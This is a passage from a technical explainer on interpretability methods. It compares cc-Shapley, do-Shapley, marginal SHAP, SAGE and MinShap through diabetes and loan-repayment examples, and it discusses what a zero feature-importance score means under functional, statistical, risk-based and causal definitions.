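The property seems wrong for debugging, because the model does use breakfast and an audit should report that. If a nurse types 60 instead of 100 for the patient above, the predicted probability of diabetes rises from 2 to 93 percent. A clinic that relied on breakfast's zero score might stop asking patients what they ate, which would make its predictions worse.

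Martin and Haufe point out that cc-Shapley keeps the information about breakfast by counting it towards glucose, the feature that breakfast helps to interpret. But an auditor who sees 17 points for glucose and none for breakfast can't tell that the prediction depends on an accurate record of the meal. Requiring a zero for breakfast makes sense when the score describes the feature's relation to the disease. The auditor needs marginal SHAP or permutation importance instead, and a negative value for breakfast there describes only the model.

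### do-Shapley values

A cc-Shapley value isn't a causal effect either. In the example, glucose gets 17 points, but lowering a patient's glucose wouldn't cure her diabetes. The method uses observed values of the feature under study rather than intervening on it, so the score includes associations that arise because the outcome affects the feature or because the two share a cause.

Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022 to measure causal contributions to the outcome. The value function is

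v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

This is the value function of causal Shapley values with the real outcome in place of the model's prediction. The high earner with a home has a repayment rate of 90 percent, compared with an average of 75. The table gives her attributions and those of the patient with the large breakfast, in percentage points:

| Method | Income | Housing | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
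| Ordinary Shapley, v(S) = E[Y \| X_S] | 10.5 | 4.5 | 17 | −30 |
| cc-Shapley | 15 | 4.5 | 17 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only do-Shapley gives housing an importance score of zero. It also gives glucose a score of zero, which is correct for someone who wants to prevent diabetes but doesn't help someone who wants to diagnose it.

Computing do-Shapley values from observational data requires strong assumptions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph, which may contain hidden confounders. The effect of setting every set of features must be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it without an experiment. Every combination of values must also have a positive probability.

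The last requirement is harder to meet when features are correlated. If every high earner owned a home and no low earner did, no amount of data could separate the effects of income and housing on repayment. Marginal SHAP doesn't have this requirement because it needs only the model's outputs.

Ten features form 1,023 non-empty sets, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that identifying the effects of the ten single features is enough to identify the effects of all these sets. The paper also gives a faster calculation, which uses the fact that many sets can have the same effect. For example, if one feature acts on the outcome only through another, setting both has the same effect as setting the later one alone. These results reduce the work but can't replace missing information. In the retention example, need influences both discounts and renewal, and nobody measured it,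 so even the effect of a discount alone isn't identifiable.

### What a zero means

The definitions by Raskutti and colleagues from the first section help to sort out these disagreements. Breakfast and housing have nearly opposite profiles:

| Kind of importance | A zero means that | Breakfast, for diabetes | Housing, for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never depends on the feature | not zero | not zero |
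| Marginal statistical | the feature alone carries no information about the outcome | zero | not zero |
| Conditional statistical | it adds no information to the other features | not zero | zero |
| Risk-based | the best model of some class does as well without it | not zero | zero |
| Causal | setting it doesn't change the distribution of the outcome | zero | zero |

(The functional entries refer to the best model for diabetes and to the bank's model. The risk-based entries assume a flexible class of models.)

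Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these zeros coincide under certain conditions:

- Functional and conditional zeros coincide if the outcome is an exact function of the features, with no noise, and the other features don't determine the one in question. The function also has to be reasonably smooth.
- Risk-based and conditional zeros coincide if the class of models contains the true distribution of the outcome and the loss is lowest only for that distribution. Squared loss, as noted earlier, fails this test.
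- Marginal and causal zeros coincide if someone assigned the feature's values at random.
- If a feature is independent of all the others, a conditional zero implies a marginal zero. The two coins show that the reverse can fail.

Of these results, only the one about random assignment links data to causes, and it is the formal basis for the advice to run an experiment on discounts. Without random assignment, an analyst must rely on causal assumptions such as those of Zhao and Hastie.

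A feature with zero importance can also be a cause of the outcome. Suppose X affects the outcome only through M, as when a training course raises wages only by improving skills. Once M is known, X adds no information about the outcome, so its conditional importance is zero even though changing X would change the outcome.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated this with two chains of three features each. Each feature after the first in a chain equals the previous one plus noise, and the outcome depends only on the last feature of each chain. They added 12 irrelevant features, for a total of 18. Where possible, they gave the importance methods the true function so that errors in a fitted model wouldn't affect the comparison.

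Correlation with the outcome assigned high importance to the early features in the chains. SAGE also assigned them importance, because they improve predictions whenever the later features are absent. MinShap, a variant that takes a feature's smallest contribution to any set instead of its average contribution, assigned them none.

MinShap is right under the conditional definition, and SAGE performs worst of all the methods tested. The result is reversed under the causal definition, because the early features do influence the outcome. SAGE still can't identify causes, because the data could have the same distribution if the outcome came first and influenced the features in the opposite order. SAGE would then give the same scores, even though none of the features would be a cause.
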